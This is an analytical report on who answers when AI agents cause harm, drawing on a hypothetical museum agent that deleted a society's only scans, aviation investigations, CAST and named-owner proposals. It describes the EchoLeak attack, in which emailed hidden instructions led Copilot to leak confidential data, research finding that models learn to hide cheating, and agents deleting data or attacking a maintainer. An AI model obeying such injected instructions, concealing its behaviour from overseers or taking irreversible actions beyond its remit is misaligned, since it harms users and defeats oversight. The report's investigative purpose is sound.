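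Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and holds the agent's owner ultimately responsible, while conceding that investigators are unlikely to find a single culprit. Burgess relies on a "downstream principle", under which the recipient of a service is responsible for deciding whether to accept it and for arranging an alternative in case it fails. The history society received a storage service from the museum, so the principle seems to imply that it should have kept another copy elsewhere. That is sensible advice for the future, but applying the principle here would have the unwelcome result of making the victim responsible for its own loss.

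Blaming a firm for deciding to deploy an agent is easiest to justify when the decision was careless. It is harder to justify for the careful version of the records firm, which tested its agent and gave 60 days' notice. That firm controlled whether to use the agent and knew some mistakes were possible, but the same is true of an organisation that hires a competent human archivist. If taking a small, well-managed risk is enough for blame, almost everyone who does anything useful deserves some blame.

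Two firms might deploy the same agent with the same poor safeguards, and only one firm's agent might destroy something valuable. The firms made equally careless decisions, so the decision to deploy can't explain why the unlucky firm would deserve more blame. Anyone who thinks that firm does deserve more blame has to accept that blame depends partly on luck.

The ten trading firms are harder to blame, because each firm's decision was safe unless enough others made the same one. A firm's responsibility therefore depends heavily on what it could reasonably have found out about the others. An exchange that sees every order might have noticed the pattern when no individual firm could. After the first collapse, every firm knows that agents of this kind can sell together, so a firm that changes nothing can't plead ignorance after the next one.

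### Whether anyone deserves blame

When nobody was careless, the argument depends on the premise that blame still seems due. Peter Königs questions this premise in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that people who worry about responsibility gaps need to specify when they arise and explain why they would be bad. People suffer serious losses from storms and illnesses without concluding that a culprit is missing. If everyone involved with the agent took proper care, the loss of the registers might be the same kind of misfortune.

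Defenders of the gap can answer that the agent was doing a job that a person would otherwise have done. A human archivist who deleted the only scans going only by a folder's name might well have deserved blame. Because the records firm gave the job to an agent, the harmful choice was made without a person who could be blamed for making it. The Irish Times makes the same comparison when it points out that nobody would doubt who was at fault if an OpenAI employee had done what the research agent did.

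This explains why harm by an agent feels different from harm by a storm, but it does not prove that someone deserves blame. The archivist would have deserved blame for ignoring a doubt that a competent person would have had, and nobody at the firm ignored such a doubt. The feeling that somebody must be punished may be only the desire for retribution that Danaher described, which can be strong even without a suitable target.

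A better reason to worry about the gap is its effect on behaviour. If an organisation can avoid blame for risky decisions by giving them to agents, it has a reason to do so even when the agents are worse at the job than people. It would also lose one of the pressures that make human staff careful. This is a serious objection to the status quo, but an organisation can face other pressures, such as having to pay for the damage. People can therefore accept that nobody deserves blame for a particular loss and still insist that somebody pay for it.

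### When accountability is said to be unachievable

*No One to Blame*, by Nguyen and colleagues, is about whether anyone can be made to answer for an incident, not whether anyone deserves to suffer for it. The researchers chose 15 papers to analyse by narrowing down 472 search results on AI and unaccountability and following up references. They then reanalysed interviews they had conducted with 27 AI professionals for an earlier project. From the papers and interviews, they derived 20 conditions in nine categories and turned each condition into a diagnostic question. They applied these questions to OpenClaw, using its documentation, the matplotlib maintainer's account of the attack and a security analysis.

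| Category | What it covers | Conditions detected in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Responsibility spread over many people, organisations or agents, or powerful firms beyond the reach of rules | 4 of 4 |
| Sanction incapacity | An actor that nobody can sue, fine or punish | 3 of 3 |
| Regulatory gap | Unclear rules, or practitioners who don't know the rules | 2 of 2 |
| Systemic ambiguity | Decisions that people cannot explain or trace | 2 of 2 |
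| Moral incapacity | An actor that cannot understand consequences or learn from them | 1 of 1 |
| Temporal rationalisation | Systems that act too fast for oversight, or oversight that decays over time | 2 of 2 |
| Accountability displacement | Ways in which responsibility shifts to other people or to the AI | 3 of 4 |
| Ideological rationalisation | Claims that AI is inevitable or too complex to govern | 0 of 1 |
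| Economic-driven prioritisation | Pressure to put profit or speed ahead of accountability | 0 of 1 |

The conditions can reinforce each other. For example, commercial secrecy makes systems harder for outsiders to understand, which makes them harder to supervise. The researchers kept eight such links, each supported by at least three passages in their material.

The total of 17 out of 20 sounds worse than it is. Three of the questions ask whether the AI is a legal person, whether it has the characteristics of a natural person and whether it can understand consequences. Every current AI system would presumably have a problem on all three, even if its owner had accepted full responsibility in writing. The questions also differ greatly in importance, so a system with five problems could be worse than one with ten. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only one system, and that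 its unusual autonomy may have raised the total.

Some of the individual findings are also open to dispute. The researchers record that the person formally responsible lacks the authority to intervene, partly because OpenClaw has no central off switch. The project as a whole does lack one, but someone who runs a single agent on a machine they control can normally stop it.

One argument that some arrangements make accountability unachievable regardless of effort is an analogy with company directors. Expertise alone doesn't make someone a director, because the position exists only under rules that create it and allow someone to hold it. Likewise, if no actor in an arrangement can explain what happened, accept judgement and face consequences, investigators can't create one by working harder.

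An appendix to the paper makes the claim look more modest. In it, the researchers sort the 20 conditions by what it would take to overcome them:

- Three require only existing measures, such as allocating responsibility clearly within an organisation.
- Ten require new arrangements, such as registering agents or changing who is liable, and people who benefit from the present arrangements may resist.
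- Three contain some problems that existing measures can solve and others that require new arrangements.
- One, unclear regulation, may require new arrangements or may make accountability impossible where no applicable rule exists.
- Three would remain under any arrangement.

The conditions in the last group are the three that apply to every AI system, and they all concern holding the AI itself accountable. They are a good reason to stop looking for ways to punish software, but they don't prevent anyone from holding its developer or operator accountable. Nguyen and colleagues mention making people liable regardless of fault as one way to relocate accountability.

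The line between effort and a change of arrangement is also unclear. If the anonymous operator in the matplotlib case had signed their statement with a real name, the maintainer would have had somebody to question and perhaps to sue, without any new law or institution. Nguyen and colleagues could say that this would have changed the arrangement, because an identifiable person had entered it. But if every success counts as a change of arrangement, the claim becomes true by definition, because no evidence could show that accountability was achievable within the old one.

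The claim is more useful as advice about who should act. If an operator stays hidden because nobody has to register an agent, the victim and the police can spend months investigating without result, and only someone with the power to make rules can fix the problem. If a company has not decided which manager answers for its agent, it can fix that itself.

### "Rogue AI" as an excuse

A rival explanation for many of these cases is that some people are responsible but want to avoid notice. In TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* (2026), Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable argues that the word "rogue" makes software failures sound like acts of rebellion and gives companies a scapegoat. He says developers are responsible for a model's basic safety, and the businesses that deploy it are responsible for its permissions and environment.

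This view fits the cases in which somebody gave an agent far more access than its job required. It fits the museum's records firm less well, because that firm was careful. Montel says that misbehaving agents are usually doing what their developers optimised them to do, but in a way the developers failed to anticipate. A defender of the responsibility gap could agree with that. The disagreement is over whether the developers should have anticipated it, and the answer will vary from case to case. Montel also works for a company that sells security products, and so has a commercial reason to present these incidents as security failures.

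The conflict with Nguyen and colleagues is smaller than their title suggests. They include blame deflection among their conditions and warn about people who describe AI as beyond human control to avoid scrutiny. A company could misuse their conclusion in the same way, by announcing after an incident that accountability was unachievable. The obvious reply is to ask who set up the arrangement and whether they could have chosen a different one. For instance, OpenClaw's standard template tells an agent "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone", and whoever wrote that line could have written something else.

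Rejecting the excuse does not identify the right person. Montel concludes that the human administrators who configured an agent's permissions are always accountable. In many organisations, that administrator would be a junior employee who followed a manager's instructions, used the vendor's default settings and had no say in whether to deploy the agent.

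## Investigating without a single cause or a culprit

Blaming the junior administrator reflects what safety researchers call the bad apple theory, the belief that a system is basically sound and will be safe once managers remove the unreliable people in it. Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide*, argues that removing a few bad apples leaves the underlying problem in place, and that accidents have no root or primary cause. People can treat an AI agent as a bad apple too. The museum could switch its agent to a different model and declare the matter closed, but the next model would have the same login, the same misleading folder names and the same instruction to cut costs.

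### The argument against root causes

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook draws on medicine to argue, in 18 short points, that catastrophes have no single root cause. Failure can have serious consequences in hospitals, airlines and power stations, so they have added alarms, backups, training and rules over time. These defences stop most small faults, so a catastrophe needs several at once, each minor enough that people had tolerated it. Because each fault is necessary but not sufficient, Cook calls it "fundamentally wrong" to pick one as the root cause. He thinks people do so because they need something specific to blame.

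That conclusion goes a little too far. Each necessary fault fits the usual definition of a root cause, as do the answers to the five whys, so the argument shows only that there are several root causes. It also applies only to well-defended systems. At PocketOS, one command was enough to cause the incident, and a reviewer who called the over-broad access token the root cause would have been roughly right.

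Some of Cook's other points apply unusually well to agents. Cook says that organisations are often vague about how much safety they will give up to save money, which leaves the decision to whoever does the work. The museum wanted to cut its costs and keep its promises to depositors, but it never said which came first. The agent in effect decided this when it deleted a folder. Cook also argues that people keep systems safe through small adjustments to changing conditions. The human archivists' habit of asking first was a safeguard of this kind, but no procedure mentioned it, so nobody noticed that it was lost when the agent took over.

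Cook is less convincing about remedies. He argues that blocking the last step before an accident does little good, because the mix of hidden faults keeps changing and the same accident is already very unlikely to recur. But many organisations run agents on the same few models with similar tools, and the deletions at Replit, AWS and PocketOS had a lot in common. A simple barrier such as a recovery period is worth having if the same accident could happen at many organisations.

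John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, applied Cook's argument to software outages in *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (Kitchen Soap, 2012). He suggested that engineers settle on a single cause partly because they find mistakes uncomfortable to discuss and want the investigation to end. Hindsight also makes causes look simpler than they were. To a reviewer who knows that the registers are gone, the word "copy" looks like an obvious warning, but before the deletion it was part of one folder name among hundreds.

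### Accidents as failures of control

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a procedure for investigators, which Cook does not. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. A safe system enforces certain constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and an accident means that its controls failed to enforce one. Leveson takes this approach because software often causes harm by doing exactly what its developers intended, in a situation where that is unsafe. Such accidents don't fit engineers' traditional view of accidents as chains of failures, in which parts break or people make errors.

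A controller can be a manager, an operator or a program. It acts on a model of the current situation, which it updates with feedback. If the model is wrong, the controller can cause harm even when nothing has broken.

In 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, as staff restarted it after maintenance. They were warming it with a liquid called ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst pellets inside and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which trapped the gas. The protective devices all worked as designed, but the pressure rose too fast for them to prevent the explosion.

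The operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot and did not respond to alarms. According to Leveson, most accident reports stop at errors like these. But the operators had no training in starting up the plant, they expected alarms during a restart, and no instrument showed them how fast the temperature was rising. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests, despite similar incidents at other Shell sites. Management had let the operators write their own start-up instructions without expert review, and government inspectors mostly checked that the right documents existed.

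Leveson's method for analysing accidents is called CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory. It has five steps:

1. Investigators define the loss and the constraint that should have prevented it. For the museum, the constraint might be that nobody permanently deletes deposited material without asking the depositor.
2. They map the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what information comes back.
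3. They work out what each controller was supposed to do, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable with the information it had.
4. They look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication, unreviewed changes or pressure to save money.
5. They recommend improvements and arrange for someone to check that these happen.

The result is an explanation of each controller's part and a list of controls to add or repair, with no root cause. For the museum, it might include the following:

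| Controller | Mistaken assumption | Missing information | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | "Copy" means that a duplicate exists | Whether there was another copy | Move files to a holding area first |
| Records firm | The museum has backups of anything valuable | Which folders belonged to outsiders | Get a list of deposits before starting |
| Collections manager | Contractors ask before deleting | The agent could delete without asking | State what nobody may delete |
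| Trustees | Somebody reviews contractors' access | Nobody had that job | Give somebody the job |

Some evidence suggests that CAST finds causes that other reviews miss. Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)*, tried it with staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Groups of two to five people analysed two real events with an expert's help, then compared their results with the official findings. Most of what they found was missing from the official findings, including mistaken engineering assumptions and the reasons behind unsafe actions.

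The trial was small, and Thomas, who led it, had co-written the handbook for a related method with Leveson. A longer list of causes is useful only if the added causes contributed to accidents, and Thomas and colleagues did not test whether fixing them would prevent accidents.

### How aviation separates learning from blame

An investigation like this depends on people admitting what they did and why. Aviation encourages this by keeping the investigation separate from any decision about blame. *Annex 13* (2024), from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets out the rules for member states. The only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents. Each state must have an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator, and investigators must have unrestricted access to the evidence without delay. They determine causes "if possible",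 so an investigation can be properly completed without finding one.

ICAO defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, and adds that identifying one does not imply fault. This is looser than Cook's account, in which every factor is necessary, and it suits AI better. A model's responses vary, so investigators can seldom prove that the museum's agent would have kept the folder if it had had another name, but they could rerun the task with each name. If the agent deleted the folder in 40 of 100 runs under its original name, and in 5 of 100 under the name "Parish registers, only scans", the original name would be a contributing factor, although it was neither necessary nor sufficient for the deletion.

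States must normally reserve certain records for safety investigations, including witness statements to investigators, cockpit voice recordings, and medical or private information. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) reproduces the reasoning from an earlier edition of the rules, which is that people may stop speaking openly to investigators if their statements can end up in disciplinary or criminal proceedings.

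A state's designated authority can release the protected records if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. The older guidance on SKYbrary also allows exceptions to this protection when there is evidence of recklessness, gross negligence or intent to cause damage.

Courts and regulators decide blame and liability in separate proceedings, using their own experts. The two sides may still need to coordinate at the accident site and when they gather facts.

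Victims' families also receive a public explanation. The law firm DAC Beachcroft stresses that the final report must be published. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that a state with a special interest in an accident, such as one whose citizens were among the victims, may send an expert to visit the site and see the factual information that investigators release.

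States don't always follow these rules. ATCNews' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* (2026) reports that some states have ended investigations early or transferred them to other organisations, so the final report came late or never appeared. ICAO's governing council responded in March 2026 with guidance on conflicts of interest. A state could, for example, ask another country to investigate. The changes will apply from November 2028.

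### Blameless reviews in software

Software companies adapted the idea for their own incident reviews, often called blameless postmortems. At Etsy, Allspaw promoted reviews in which engineers could describe what they had done, seen and expected without fear of punishment. Under Google's published guidance, reviewers should assume that everyone meant well and acted on the information they had. Google's sample report still has a heading for root causes, so a company can adopt blameless reviews without accepting Cook's argument.

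These companies copied only part of aviation's arrangement. A company usually investigates itself and decides how much to publish, and its internal review doesn't lead to a separate hearing on liability. Its engineers also have less legal protection than pilots. A manager may promise not to punish anyone, but this doesn't keep incident reports out of court, as Capital One found. So engineers have more reason to be guarded, and outsiders learn less than the families of air crash victims do.

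### Applying the approach to AI agents

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show how investigators could test their three kinds of factor (system, contextual and cognitive). An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it.

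| Kind of factor | Possible explanation | Records that would help test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The software around the model did not filter out the instructions or stop the data from leaving | Logs from that software, its documentation and its history of changes |
| Contextual | Copilot could read an inbox to which an attacker could write | The email, the user's request and details of Copilot's tools |
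| Cognitive | The model did not distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's, or it did and complied anyway | The model's written reasoning, outputs and actions |

Microsoft's public advisories did not include the records needed to choose between the two cognitive explanations, which call for different remedies. Better detection of hidden instructions might solve the problem if the model failed to recognize them as hostile, but it would do little if the model recognized them and complied anyway.

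Even complete records might not settle the question, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its output. Training can make this worse. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that when developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it can learn to hide the behaviour. Aviation protects witness statements for a similar practical reason. Punishing people for what they disclose makes the record less useful.

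The framework is weakest on management. Ezell and colleagues drew partly on a four-level classification of aviation accidents, in which two levels cover supervision and the wider organisation. Their own categories cover how developers built the agent, what it was working with and what it got wrong, but not budgets, supervisors or regulators. An investigator using these categories would classify the museum's over-broad login as excessive tool access, but would need a method like CAST to find out why nobody had reviewed it.

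Companies can respond to an incident before anyone has traced it to one defect. Microsoft advises teams to reduce the harm in the first hour, for example by restricting access, and to spend the next day looking for related problems and extending those measures. Permanent changes to the model or its safeguards can take longer.

### What an independent investigator would need

In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a US National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the agency that investigates air crashes. Ezell and colleagues specify what outside investigators should be able to obtain, though they don't design such a body. Each incident report would identify the exact model and system version, describe the agent's tools and include logs with sensitive details removed. Developers and operators would have to provide fuller logs, technical documentation and records of recent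 changes on request. After a severe incident, investigators might also receive the code around the model and be given secure access to the model, so they could rerun the events under the same conditions.

Without a law, all of this would depend on companies' cooperation. Ezell and colleagues want governments to require companies to keep and share important incident data, but they warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse it. They also note that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from recording incidents in detail. They do not propose an equivalent of aviation's protected witness statements, although only staff may know why they gave an agent so much access.

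Investigators would also need companies to keep records long enough. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. The false tip in Philadelphia went undiscovered for more than twice that long. It came from Anthropic's own testing, so those limits may not have applied. But if a customer's agent had sent it, the log might have been gone by the time anyone discovered the tip.

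The US Cyber Safety Review Board shows how fragile an investigator without legal powers can be. The government created it in 2022 to review major cybersecurity incidents, but it could not compel anyone to give evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

### Whether blaming the system protects its designers

Critics of blame-free investigation worry that "the system failed" can come to mean that nobody has to answer for the failure. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that hands decisions to a policy or process, leaving the people affected with nobody to hold accountable. An airline gate agent, for example, may have to apply a policy they cannot change, and passengers' complaints to the agent never reach whoever wrote it.

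An algorithm can serve the same purpose. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit that accuses the US insurer UnitedHealth of using an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every coverage decision. People made choices on either account. If the algorithm made the decisions, someone chose to let it, and if reviewers made them, they can explain their reasons.

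A good systems analysis can expose such choices instead of hiding them. Leveson's account of Moerdijk covers the operators, the plant's designers and managers, and the inspectors who overlooked possible violations. Leveson also notes that the official report gave no reason for the important decision to leave the automatic control system without an emergency stop during start-up. Investigators can leave blame to others and still insist that the people who made a decision explain it, and the critics are right about investigations that don't.

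In a just culture, an organisation reviews incidents without blaming people for honest mistakes, but can still punish recklessness or deliberate harm. One common test is whether another competent person in the same position might have done the same thing. If so, punishing the individual is unlikely to prevent a repeat. Reason (1997) suggests that people in an anxious organisation may punish the individual anyway, because they repeat whatever relieves their anxiety, whether or not it works.

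The test would probably clear the careful version of the records firm, but it would not clear an executive who had ignored several reports of an agent deleting the wrong files. In an internal review, management usually applies the test, and its own decisions may be among the causes, so the case for an outside investigator is strongest here.

Just culture protects staff so that the next customer will be safer, but it does less for victims such as the history society, which has already lost its records. Relatives of air crash victims can read a public report and bring a claim in a separate court, but a company's internal review may not give the society an explanation or a hearing. Compensation is a separate problem.

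Victims can also help explain what went wrong. Killoran and Park argue that investigators should treat public blame as evidence about where a system failed, even when people direct it at the AI. They distinguish three kinds of complaint. "I don't know how it works" suggests that the organisation explained too little, and "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that people had too little control. Calling the AI unethical suggests that it broke a moral rule people care about.

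Killoran and Park wrote an opinion piece and did not test how often such complaints lead to a real fault. People may also blame whoever is most visible or, like the mock jurors, whoever is left. Complaints are therefore better as leads than as findings. If the history society protested that nobody had asked before deleting its scans, the complaint would help investigators see that contacting depositors was nobody's job, which the agent's log might not show.

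## Naming an accountable person in advance

Nobody at the museum was responsible for contacting depositors because nobody had thought about it before the agent started work. Under several proposals, an organisation would decide who will answer for an agent's actions before switching it on. That person or body would then have to answer after an incident even if investigators never found a decisive step. Reid and colleagues suggest this as a way to deal with diffuse causation. Accountability can attach to people who already hold a role, such as a system's owner or whoever approves its use.

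### What an organisation has to settle

Naming an accountable person achieves little on its own. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins Hospital, proposes "authorized agency", which has four parts: limits on what the agent may do, a person who authorised those limits, that person's power to stop the agent, and a traceable path from each action back to that person. An organisation also needs a plan for when the named person leaves.

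The limits have to be specific. Schiavi considers "the agent can use email" too vague, and wants the limits to state which kinds of message the agent may send, to whom and for what purposes, and when it must stop or ask its owner. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, which expense limits apply and how much money it may transfer in total. The hardware blocks anything outside those limits and logs the attempt.

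The owner is whoever authorises the agent's limits. In Schiavi's version, the owner remains answerable even if the agent exceeds them. An owner who answers for an agent must also be able to stop it. Reid and colleagues would let the people who supervise agents pause a task, withdraw access to tools and reverse actions that haven't yet taken effect. Without these powers, supervisors can approve what an agent does but can't intervene when it goes wrong. Schiavi adds that owners must be able to use this power without their institution penalising them. A manager who would lose a bonus for pausing the agent doesn't have that power in practice.

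The records should show who authorised which limits and when, as well as what the agent did. IMDA also recommends recording whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular user, since the same agent may do both on the same day.

### The museum's incident with a named owner

Suppose the museum had appointed its collections manager as the agent's owner. The written limits allow the agent to delete folders that nobody has opened for three years, except those on a list of outside deposits. The manager can suspend the agent's login at any time, the records firm keeps a full log, and the director takes over if the manager leaves. The agent deletes the history society's scans, which are missing from the list because the museum accepted them by letter before it had a standard deposit agreement.

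The society notices the loss and contacts the manager, whose name appears in the museum's notice to depositors. The manager suspends the agent that morning. Within a week, the manager explains to the society and the trustees what the agent was allowed to do, who decided this and why the folder was unprotected. They don't have to agree first on whether the root cause was the incomplete list, the folder's name or the agent's inference.

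The trustees ask why nobody had checked the list. The manager shows them an email asking the director for two weeks to compare it with older correspondence, and the director's reply refusing the time. The society now has an explanation and people to question, including the director, but the registers are still gone and the arrangement doesn't pay for them.

### A company, a department, a role or a person

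The proposals differ most in how precisely they identify who is accountable. The loosest and oldest is in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. It describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Each party can blame the others, because the model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company that deployed the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the power to buy things, and the airline could have insisted on human consent.

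The white paper proposed that at least one "human entity", which can be a corporation, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it. This means an AI system can't be the only accountable party, but it doesn't determine which of the four parties in the cheesecake case should be accountable. Shavit and colleagues made no strong recommendation on that. They hoped that developers, deployers and users would agree on basic precautions, so that people could later see who had failed to take them.

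Singapore's framework for AI agents goes further by addressing responsibility within the organisation. The government launched it in January 2026 as guidance for companies, according to the digital ministry's notice *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised it in May after more than 60 companies commented. Under the framework, organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for them. IMDA suggests dividing the work among senior leaders, product teams, security teams and users, and tying each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The last option still leaves an accountable person to be identified, because a supervising agent can't be held accountable either.

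Dividing the work means people answer for what they control. At the accounting firm PwC in Singapore, which uses three cooperating agents to draft parts of internal reports, one team advises on risk, another builds and monitors the system, and the users check each draft. But the teams could end up blaming each other, like the parties to the plane ticket. PwC avoids this by also having a "use case owner", who remains accountable for whether the firm should use the agents for this purpose and for making sure people supervise them.

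Reid and colleagues want every agent to have a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. Schiavi is the strictest and insists on a publicly named human being, rather than "the system" or "the team". The appeal is obvious in the matplotlib case, where the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was a private individual with no departments or roles. But publishing a name gives an angry crowd somebody to harass. A register of these names that only courts and regulators could search would provide most of the benefit, at least for agents that individuals run at home.

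| Version | Who answers | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues | At least one person, company or other legal entity | Which one |
| IMDA | The organisation, with duties divided among teams | Whether one person has overall charge |
| Reid and colleagues | The named owner of each agent and the holders of set roles | Who answers when no organisation governs all the agents |
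| Schiavi, in Undark | One publicly named person | How to make an unwilling operator register |

### A precedent in British banking

Naming a person meets only half of Bovens's definition of accountability, which also requires a forum that can question the person and impose consequences. British banking has had both since March 2016, under the Senior Managers Regime. The regime followed the financial crisis and a parliamentary inquiry, which complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The government later extended the regime to insurers and most other financial firms.

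A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and banks keep a map of how these fit together, which makes gaps easier to see. Firms must also give new managers the information they need to take over. If a bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager, but only if they can show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The original plan would have required managers to prove they had taken such steps, but the government announced in October 2015 that it would drop that requirement.

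A failure at the bank TSB closely resembles the problem of an agent that an outside firm runs. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure the bank properly checked whether its supplier was ready. The regulator did not accuse him of causing the technical faults, and it could judge his conduct without finding the decisive fault in the software.

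Such penalties have been rare. The first senior manager to be fined was Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who had to pay £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. That case concerned Staley's own conduct, not a failure to supervise others. Abarca's fine came seven years after the regime began, and few have been published since.

The number may be low because managers have become more careful, or because regulators find it difficult to prove that a manager's steps were unreasonable. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, most of the senior managers it surveyed said that behaviour had improved, but they were answering their own regulator. The regime is good evidence that an industry can name responsible people in advance and keep the list up to date, but much weaker evidence that those people will face consequences.

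### When the named person could not have prevented the harm

The main objection to naming someone in advance is that an organisation can give a person responsibility without the knowledge, time or authority to carry it out. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related danger, which she calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control, which protects the system and the company behind it.

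One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable speed readings. They had rarely practised this because the autopilot normally did it. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion concentrated on those rather than on how the automation had contributed to them.

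The owner of an AI agent could easily end up in the same position. Shavit and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a party might be held responsible for something it couldn't reasonably have prevented. Nguyen and colleagues call a similar condition nominal responsibility, in which someone is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. Their evidence is only three passages from the papers they reviewed and three from their interviews, which is enough to show that some experts recognise the problem but not how common it is.

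The objection is stronger against punishing the named person than against requiring an explanation from them. The museum's director owes an explanation just by holding the post, but should be dismissed only for some failure of their own. The Senior Managers Regime makes the same distinction with its test of reasonable steps.

Naming someone is therefore fair if they know what they are accepting, can refuse it, understand what the agent can do, and can change its limits or stop it. They should answer for their own decisions about the agent, and whoever overrules them should answer for that. The museum's manager met these conditions until the director refused the extra two weeks, and the email is evidence of this. A junior administrator who has to use the vendor's default settings on a manager's orders meets hardly any of them.

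Time is the condition organisations can most easily overlook, because agents act faster than people can check. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, since a reviewer who approves everything within seconds may not be reading. However, a reviewer may also rarely overrule an agent because it makes few mistakes. Reid and colleagues propose the better test of adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

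Companies can also reduce the number of decisions that need a person. Dayos, a software company described in IMDA's framework, sorts requests to its IT support agent by how much harm a mistake could do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests on its own, such as password resets, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions. An owner could reasonably answer for an agent with these limits. The museum's agent would probably have needed approval to delete anything permanently, since IMDA lists permanent deletion among the irreversible actions that call for approval.

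Heavy penalties could make sensible people refuse the role. Nguyen and colleagues warn that relying on sanctions can discourage people from taking accountability seriously before anything goes wrong, and recommend rewards as well.

### Known parties that did not answer

Choosing an owner fairly helps only if the owner then answers for the incident. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined what developers and deployers of AI systems did after harm became public. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of alleged harms and near misses that volunteers and editors compile, mostly from news reports. It held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports when they downloaded it in March 2025.

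One study sorted all the incidents in a database by who had been harmed and whether the developer and deployer were known. It then examined the 638 reports attached to the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had recorded a response, and finally compared incidents that had received a response with similar ones that hadn't. Both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5% of all incidents, so a missing name was usually not the obstacle to a response.

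The editors had meant to tag only official statements from the organisations responsible as responses, but just five of the 163 reports they tagged met that definition. In all five, the organisation said it intended to learn from the incident but did not explain what it had learned or would do differently. Other organisations commented only when journalists or regulators asked, and often blamed somebody else. After accusations that *Sports Illustrated* had published articles by invented authors, its publisher blamed an outside supplier. The developer of an algorithm that detected sepsis poorly in a hospital pointed out that customers could adjust it themselves.

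| Developer and deployer | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a tagged response |
|---|---|---|
| Known, and the same organisation | 45% | 33% |
| Both unknown | 9.4% | 29% |

These figures imply that about 4% of incidents in the first group had a tagged response, compared with about 15% in the second. The higher rate reflects where the public demanded action. It doesn't show that anonymous parties are more accountable, and it gives little information about who met those demands. Most incidents in the second group involved deepfakes, and the responses came from victims, parents, schools and politicians who demanded action because they had nobody to hold responsible. In one case, at a New Jersey high school, they helped prompt new legislation.

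The database is also a poor sample of AI incidents because it depends on English-language news and a few very active contributors. Companies may also have answered their victims privately. There is still good support for the researchers' more modest finding that having an identifiable party doesn't ensure accountability. Many well-known companies gave no public account that the database's editors could find.

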